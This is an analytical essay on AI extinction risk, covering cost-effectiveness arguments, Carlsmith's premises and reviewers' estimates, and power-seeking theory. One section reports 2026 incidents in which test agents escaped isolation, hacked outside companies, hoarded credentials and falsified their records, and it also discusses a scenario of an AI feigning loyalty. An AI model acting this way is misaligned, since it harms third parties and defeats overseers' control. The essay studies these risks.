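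Lifland concluded that these numbers were too uncertain to rank existential risk work against global health work, and that anyone who strongly favours the former may need to care about future people. One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that after roughly the first billion dollars, each further dollar might achieve 10 to 100 times less. That would raise the AI figure to between $3,750 and $37,500, so AI safety could easily be less cost-effective than malaria nets. Another commenter pointed out that people alive today will gradually die of other causes, so a catastrophe in 2090 would kill relatively few of them, and those few would be old. This correction is small for someone who expects the danger within ten years but large for someone considering a whole century.

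Leaving out future people also changes how AI compares with other dangers. For a longtermist, a nuclear war that humanity recovers from is far less bad than extinction. By Ord's figures, full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so the case for preventing nuclear war becomes much stronger when only present lives count.

Another advantage of pandemic work is that the case for it doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Shulman and Thornley therefore reason that lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. AI takeover has never happened, so its risk can't be estimated from past frequency in this way. Someone who counts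 only living people will probably fund pandemic defences before AI safety if they distrust speculative probabilities, but not if they believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think that governments can't base policy on its best-known argument. Many citizens reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Following the argument would also require too much sacrifice. A government that did so might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose its voters' support.

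They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They say that the best measures against AI and pandemic risks already pass this test, and that later measures partly duplicate earlier ones. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would alone cut the total risk by half a percentage point, and so would an early-warning system that halves the chance of destruction after an escape. But if both are adopted, the second cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved it.

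This is plausible while governments spend little. But Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the gap between the two policies, which could be wide if the only effective measures require large sacrifices. A long halt to AI development, for example, might harm living people more than it helps them and still be worthwhile to a longtermist.

Longtermism adds most clearly to the case for what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It would save very few people now alive, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. But citizens may want to pay for it on moral grounds, and a government can include that willingness to pay in its analysis. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the country could spend $1.65 billion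 a year on refuges.

Longtermists can try to raise that sum by persuading people. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the share of respondents who thought extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley oppose lobbying, even in private, for more than citizens are willing to pay. They worry that such lobbying would give people some reason to fear that longtermists would sacrifice the present generation if they had the power.

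### How advocates changed their public argument

Nanda's 2022 essay was advice to other effective altruists, who often introduced newcomers to longtermism before telling them about AI. Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander gave similar advice in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He complained that discussions of AI risk often began with the moral importance of descendants in the year 30,000, even though the danger was that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Opening with the danger would also focus the argument on whether it was real, the question that most needed settling. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise held that curbing existential risk seems important without any big philosophical ideas.

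Lifland felt that the new pitch was somewhat dishonest, since nobody had shown that people who ignore future generations should put these risks first. Alexander replied that such precise comparisons mattered little to ordinary people, but also said that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Alexander's own view therefore went further than the case that counts only people alive today, because it included a reason to care about extinction beyond the deaths themselves.

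MacAskill, answering Alexander, preferred to promote what longtermists fundamentally believe, because people who joined only out of fear for themselves might leave if AI progress slowed. They might also decide that AI's benefits to living people were worth the risk and try to speed it up. Bostrom has since asked how soon existing people should want superintelligence. MacAskill was also unsure that the new message would be more popular. In tests by the research group Rethink, the public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, and AI came last among about ten dangers that the government might prepare for.

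Public arguments nevertheless moved toward Alexander's approach. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes the passage and objects that the number of experts who share a belief is no substitute for evidence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same claim to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jim Rutt noted when interviewing Soares that the book opens with a quotation calling for the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

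In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*), Soares compared AI to an aeroplane without landing gear, whose engineers think they have an 80% chance of building some during the flight. Nobody would board such a plane, and the comparison works even for a listener who has never thought about future generations.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, this version of the argument reached its largest audience yet. Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) also quotes Coxon's warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".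 Coxon argued that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to take such a risk. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon did not dismiss the safety work as fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The 10% is a personal estimate that many experts would dispute, but if it is roughly right, an American is about a hundred times more likely to die from AI in the next ten years than in a car accident.

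The response shows that the public debate now depends little on longtermism. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent, but was furious that a company would knowingly build something it believed might kill everyone. Newport did blame a Silicon Valley "salvation ideology" for the companies' recklessness, but the disagreement about the danger was over what the technology can do to people alive now.

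### Whether this is still expected-value reasoning

Leaving out future generations does not change the method: Shulman and Thornley still multiply a change in probability by a number of lives, and the result still depends on guesses. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, a pseudonymous safety researcher, rejects the label "longtermist" for the field but works in it "for consequentialist reasons", meaning for the results the work may have. A critic who objects to the method can fairly say that the present-lives case removes only the premise about future generations.

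Removing that premise limits what the method can justify. Without a vast future population to offset a tiny probability, there are only about eight billion people to save, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundredth of a life. Holden Karnofsky's reasoning in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* reflects this limit. He is convinced that AI risk deserves attention mostly because it is "really, really big" and neglected, and is less sure that a very small risk would deserve it.

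A person can also care about large risks without maximising anything. Nanda describes the present-lives case as related to, but much weaker than, the principle of maximising expected utility, and observes that nearly everyone wants bridges and aeroplanes to fail far less often than once in a thousand times. That seems right, but unlike a collapsing bridge, extinction would kill everyone at once. If a road-safety programme lowers the risk of death by one in a thousand for each of 340 million people, it will save close to 340,000 of them. If an AI programme does the same by lowering the risk of extinction, there is a 99.9% chance that it saves nobody and a 0.1% chance that it saves everybody. Both programmes give each citizen the same protection for the same price, but an official who wants to be confident of saving someone would prefer the road-safety programme.

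A single donor or researcher has an even smaller chance of making a difference. Lifland suggests that a day's work by an average safety researcher might lower the risk by one in a million or less. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but someone who refuses to act on such small probabilities can reject this argument as consistently as the longtermist one. Nanda's comparison with bridges supports a national safety programme better than one person's choice of career.

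Some other rules for dealing with catastrophe still count future generations. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) proposes that cost-benefit analysis should not apply to irreversible ruin, because the harm is effectively infinite and outweighs any possible gain. This argument rests partly on the value of the future that would be lost, so it still relies on the longtermist premise. It also gives tiny probabilities more weight, since any chance above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite.

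Coxon's complaint about private companies suggests an argument that doesn't depend on adding up lives. People may object to a stranger risking their lives without their consent, whatever the expected benefits. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. Soares is unsure, but insists that anyone who goes ahead must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. The argument applies only if the risk is well above zero, because even driving a car endangers strangers a little. It also bears mainly on what AI companies may do, and is little help to a government or donor deciding how much to spend on safety research.

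## Whether estimates of extinction risk from AI are exaggerated

If Greaves and MacAskill's other inputs are kept, AI safety work is as cost-effective as malaria nets when the risk of catastrophe is about 0.3%, counting only people alive today, or one in four million, assuming the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. Informed people's estimates of the risk range from just below one in four million to above 77%. Many critics think the high estimates are far too high, and some doubt that anyone can usefully quantify the risk at all.

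### Carlsmith's six premises

Most people who publish a probability of catastrophe give a single number. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, also showed the calculation in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report splits the route to catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The table below uses the short names that the philosopher David Thorstad gave the premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

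| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build powerful, agentic AI systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking: some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
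| Disempowerment: the problem grows until humanity has lost all control | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An agentic system makes and carries out plans. A "powerful" system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. Carlsmith suggested a trillion dollars of damage as the threshold for a high-impact failure.

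The final 5% covers outcomes in which people permanently lose control of the world but may survive, so quoting it as a probability of extinction exaggerates that risk. But it covers only one route to disaster, and leaves out a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to hold power forever.

Modest changes to the premises' probabilities change the overall estimate substantially. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points and treating the last as certain increases the total from 5% to 13%, while lowering all six by ten points reduces it to 1.6%. About a year after the report, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite that figure as an example of the view that catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously.

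### Where the reviewers parted ways

Twelve invited reviewers read the report and gave their own estimates. The lowest was Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million. The highest, from Nate Soares, was above 77%, almost four million times as large. The table compares Carlsmith with five of the twelve: Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress; Eli Lifland; the philosopher David Wallace; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; and Thorstad.

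| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
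| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad thought powerful AI systems were more likely than Carlsmith did. Nearly all of the gap between their total estimates comes from two other premises. Thorstad's estimate is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. With Carlsmith's numbers for those two premises and Thorstad's for the other four, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%, close to Garfinkel's.

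Wallace's total, by contrast, is low because Wallace doubted that such systems would exist by 2070. With Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, Wallace's total would have been 11%, about twice Carlsmith's. Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected such systems to take longer to arrive. Aschenbrenner, whose total was 0.5%, also thought that systems which escape correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, and gave the catastrophe premise just 50%.

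Soares used three steps instead of six: an 85% chance that the systems are possible, a 95% chance that aligning them is hard, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if both are true. Soares was pessimistic largely about people, arguing that an incompetent civilisation could fail at alignment even if it isn't very hard, and then respond badly to warning shots, the smaller accidents that might alert everyone to the danger. One anonymous reviewer, by contrast, gave the power-seeking premise only a 10% chance, trusting warning shots and the corrections that follow them to prevent the worst failures.

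### The multi-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, but the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for the individual premises multiply to 44%. Kokotajlo and Soares both suspected that Carlsmith's format of multiplying premises pushes the total down, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy.

People are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100%, so multiplying many of their estimates together tends to give too low a result. Someone with no opinion who gives each of six premises a 50% chance ends up at 1.6%, and with ten premises at 0.1%. An author can therefore make almost any event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps.

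People also forget to update their estimates as they move from one premise to the next. When they reach Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, they are supposed to imagine a world in which companies found alignment very hard, deployed the systems anyway, and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. A civilisation that has failed so often will probably fail again, but a reader may answer as if those failures had not happened.

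A catastrophe can also happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises being true. Lifland pointed out that someone might deploy a system that isn't even superficially attractive. Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40% by any route, compared with 30% by Carlsmith's.

Multiplication is still valid if every conditional probability is right. The bias can also inflate the risk, if the list contains the steps needed for survival instead of extinction. Soares thought survival required many things to go right. If it requires six, each with an 80% chance, humanity has only a 26% chance of surviving. A sensible precaution is to make the estimate both ways and explain any difference. But the fallacy can't account for the lowest estimates. Thorstad's total is tiny because of two extreme figures, and a reluctance to assign extreme probabilities can't explain a figure of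 0.1% for a single premise.

### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

Thorstad's 2026 paper attacks the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, which is instrumental convergence. Bostrom inferred it from the usefulness of means such as resources, but Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
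- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the observation that power is useful supports only Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he had no chance of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. For Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to hold, an AI system would have to care so little about such things that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

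A system can be misaligned without being dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes. For example, a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in Carlsmith's sense, a system must either give very little weight to avoiding the disempowerment of humanity or give some other goal so much weight that nothing outweighs it. The known failures of training are much smaller. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a model trained on nearly all of human writing would not make such mistakes.

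To illustrate this, Thorstad used a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused and explained that the aim of curing cancer was to save lives and prevent suffering. The model also rejected the plan of collecting keys without opening chests.

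Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), imagined an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

**Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*B*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]**

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *B*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is an average over all the rewards the agent might have. A state therefore has more power if an agent in it could do well under many different goals.

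Turner and colleagues then compared options by counting how many arrangements of rewards favor each one. Suppose one of ten states is permanent shutdown, and the agent can stay in whichever state it likes best. If we shuffle the ten rewards in every possible way, shutdown is best in only a tenth of the cases. In this sense, most agents would avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that most agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

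Thorstad makes three objections. First, the theorems concern shutdown, and an agent can prefer to stay switched on without wanting to rule the world. Second, the danger would be easy to fix. Engineers could replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of a hundred harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting of states, most agents would go there. Third, if a clever agent would avoid Dreamland because it is much like being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

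The remaining objection is that we can learn little about a trained agent from shuffling its rewards. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Giving Thorstad more crimes to choose from, such as blackmail and murder, doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

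These are good objections to the theorems, but they don't show that AI is safe. Bales and colleagues more usefully conclude that both sides should study the goals AI systems are likely to acquire, rather than goals in general. They note that some critics also reason about desires picked at random, and that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. They also consider the related objection that a truly intelligent system would reflect on its goals and abandon monstrous ones, and reply that many capable people in history have threatened millions without giving up such goals.

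Thorstad's paper leaves Catastrophic Goal Pursuit without a general argument in its favour, but a figure as low as 0.1% for alignment difficulty also needs positive evidence that developers will find alignment easy. The closest thing to such evidence in the paper is the good moral sense of language models like GPT-4o.

### What models did in 2026

A later incident tested how closely models' actions follow the moral reasoning they can recite. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal security tests in July 2026, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the tests, each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately and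 without internet access, but they used a shared software store to exchange messages, reached the internet through it, and attacked outside companies.

OpenAI invited three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already work out the flags but believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents gained nothing.

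GPT-4o gave Thorstad the right answers about tumours, and the agents in July often had the right answers too. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but carried on to get a solution. Another concluded that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. It found the first three by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

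In July Anthropic explained that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, as it had repeatedly written in its reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the incident from various points and edited the evidence about whether the targets were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and regrets basing strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Asking GPT-4o what it would do has the same weakness, because it also relies on the model's own statements. Anthropic also cites another model, Claude Fable 5, which called price-fixing unethical but later fixed prices in a simulated business and justified it.

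#### What the incidents mean for each premise

The incidents bear most directly on alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Two leading companies tried to build well-behaved models but built ones that knowingly or recklessly broke into other people's computers. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This makes Thorstad's figure of 0.1% for alignment difficulty hard to defend. There is also some evidence of progress, because in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. All these models ran without the safeguards the companies put on their public products.

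The agents also sought power in a limited sense. They collected passwords and administrator rights because these were useful for almost anything they might try next, and OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the "collective". This is good evidence for Goal Pursuit, but only weak evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because the agents were trying to pass a test. In its four cases, Anthropic found no coordination, goals beyond the task or attempts to evade oversight. One of its research models stopped an attack as soon as it realised the target was real, though in most reruns it kept going.

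Scott Alexander sees the July attack as a direct answer to sceptics. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that early language models only predicted text, but companies wanted agents and so trained them to succeed at tasks. He says this gave them goals based on success, including the goal of becoming more capable. If so, further training strengthens goals that compete with the morality a model absorbs from human writing. OpenAI's evidence partly supports this. OpenAI had trained the model most responsible for the attack to be persistent and to collaborate, and saw elaborate cheating become more common over one training run. But Anthropic found that its models' biased reasoning did not increase during training.

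Early reports understated the deception involved in the attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of models misleading their users. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and had falsified them on a small scale in about 7% of the runs examined. The agents meant to fool the scorer, but a person investigating them would have read the same records.

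Most of these incidents were accidents of careless testing, in which models had internet access they should not have had. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

The incidents provide much less evidence about disempowerment. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, and by 23 July the company had shut down the family of models responsible and locked away the files needed to run them. People were still in control, but they were slow. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on a message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant. The agents made little effort to hide from people, so the episode is a poor test of whether companies could stop a more capable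 system that did try to hide.

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says it has since isolated its test systems better and expanded its monitoring. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were optimistic because they expected events like this to prompt corrections. The same attack can therefore justify a higher estimate for power-seeking and a lower one for disempowerment. The incidents are not evidence for or against the catastrophe premise, which is that a permanent loss of control would ruin humanity's future.

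They do make it harder to doubt that powerful, agentic systems will exist by 2070. If Wallace and Garfinkel now gave the possibility premise 90% and kept their other answers, Wallace's overall estimate would rise from 2% to 15% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.2%.

### Runaway intelligence and Pinker's objections

Many of the most frightening forecasts also assume that AI systems will improve themselves very quickly. According to the singularity hypothesis, human-level AI will soon lead to far more capable AI, because the systems will do the research that produces their successors. Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). New ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, so the same progress takes ever more effort. Even if most of the process speeds up, it can still stall on the slowest step, such as running a physical experiment or building a chip factory.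 In fields such as computer chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance.

Thorstad's points count against a sudden explosion, but Carlsmith's premises don't require one. Bales and colleagues describe two other ways for AI systems to gain power. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of merely capable systems could act together, and people may hand over control voluntarily because the systems are useful. Slower progress matters mainly because it gives people time to notice and fix problems, which is roughly why Aschenbrenner expected problems to be fairly easy to correct unless AI improved explosively.

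The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of intelligence behind forecasts of AI doom. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he confirms that he has criticised such forecasts since at least 2015 and called most of them "preposterous" in September. He argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine, whereas real intelligent systems are mechanisms that solve some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments.

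Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the argument requires only the common-sense fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's errors, and in 2023 that ChatGPT would improve exponentially. GPT-4 overcame many of those errors, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander concedes that progress will eventually level off, but argues that nobody has shown it will do so just below the human level. Alexander also cites research finding that animals and AI models that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others.

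Alexander clearly has the better argument about AI's abilities. But this mostly affects the possibility premise, to which even Thorstad assigned a 75% probability. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because a system that must test its plans in the physical world will take longer to defeat humanity and give people more chances to notice.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also objected that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not bring a desire to dominate. The people he criticises mostly agree, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They fear that a system would seek power as a means to some quite different goal. Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting all of it answers that fear better than Pinker's objection does.

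In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he once relied on a similar objection, that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts this among the arguments that first occur to people and have well-known replies. Learning the replies has made him more willing to take the problem seriously, though not a believer in doom.

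Pinker has also argued that people can design AI systems to be safe, and that companies have every reason to do so because disasters are bad for business. Bales and colleagues answer that good intentions are not enough if developers can't foresee how a system will behave. The events of July support this reply, since OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in not attacking Hugging Face.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group that included Alexander, Kokotajlo and Lifland. In one of its endings, an AI system pretends to be loyal while it cures diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker also criticizes Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three.

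A story this detailed is certain to be wrong in many places, and readers tend to find vivid stories more probable than they should. This could inflate estimates of risk, just as long chains of premises can deflate them. But the implausibility of one story is little evidence about the total risk. A detailed prediction of one car crash will almost certainly prove false, even though crashes are common. To show that Alexander's estimate of one in five is too high, Pinker has to argue against the general claim that AI systems will escape human control.

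### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking where precise-sounding odds of an AI doomsday come from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examined that question in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from a physical theory, but no past event resembles extinction by AI and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

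Forecasters can sometimes earn trust through a good record, but a record is weak evidence of how well they predict rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Most likely none of the disasters happens, and the two records then look almost equally good, although the forecasts differ by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that experts' estimates are too high because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of them.

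Critics are right that nobody can check these estimates in the usual ways. But if the estimates are that unreliable, critics can't know that they are exaggerated either. Thorstad's one in five million has no better track record than Soares's 77%. A government that ignores the risk is also relying on a judgement that the risk is small enough to ignore.

Whether the estimates are exaggerated matters more for some policies than for others. Isolating dangerous tests from the internet and requiring companies to report incidents would have been worthwhile in 2026 whatever anyone thought about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures like these, but less well for a long halt to AI development, which would impose large losses on people alive today. A halt is reasonable if the risk is 20% and very hard to justify if it is one in a million, so a government has to form some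 view of the probability to decide. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test also requires one.

### What a gap of millions does and does not show

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers read the same report and answered mostly the same questions, but their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of almost four million. The shared evidence and methods evidently did little to narrow their answers, so nobody should be confident in any single figure. Without the two lowest estimates, from Thorstad and an anonymous reviewer who answered "below 0.001%", the range is 0.4% to 77%, a factor of about 200. All ten remaining estimates are above the 0.3% that the present-lives case needs.

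The middle of the twelve answers depends on how it is calculated. The ordinary average is about 17%, the median is about 3%, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes the twelfth root, is about 1%. Partly for this reason, it would be a mistake to assume that the truth lies in the middle. The twelve respondents also do not represent experts in general, since they were invited as individuals.

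If we think each reviewer is equally likely to be right, expected-value reasoning favours the ordinary average, which is dominated by the high estimates. Without Thorstad's estimate the average barely changes, but without Soares's and Kokotajlo's it falls to 6%. Someone who is 90% confident in Thorstad's figure and gives the remaining 10% to Carlsmith's original 5% should still put the risk at 0.5%. Treating the risk as negligible therefore requires being almost certain that the sceptics are right, rather than just finding them more convincing. However, anyone can raise the average by naming a high number, so it is only as good as the reasons for taking the high estimates seriously.

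People can be uncertain about the risk of extinction and still act to reduce it. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he says he is far too uncertain about extinction to recommend any position on it. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the risk by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

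More discussion may not close the gap. After a forecasting tournament revealed a similar divide, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. The experts in Field's survey also disagreed about how near AGI is.

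The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answers to even their strongest questions would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If that is typical, an incident like the one in July will move most people's estimates a little and leave the two sides far apart.

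## Whether anyone can know that safety work improves the far future

A high probability of catastrophe is a reason to fund safety work only if the work lowers that probability. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of AI catastrophes, but nobody has measured that share, and some attempts to make AI safer may make it more dangerous. Some critics go further and argue that nobody can tell whether any act does more good than harm over the whole future.

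### Effects that cancel out

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the difference in timing almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child does is then an effect of helping the old lady.

Such effects spread, because each changed life changes others, and the number of changed lives grows with every generation. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought instead that the effects die away like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects also don't cancel exactly. If each effect is equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, a million of them will leave the total about 800 units from zero on average. The benefit of one safe crossing is small by comparison, so we can't be much more than 50% confident that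 helping her will turn out for the best.

Greaves regards this "simple" cluelessness as harmless because expected value depends on what we have reason to believe. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out when we compare the expected values of helping and not helping.

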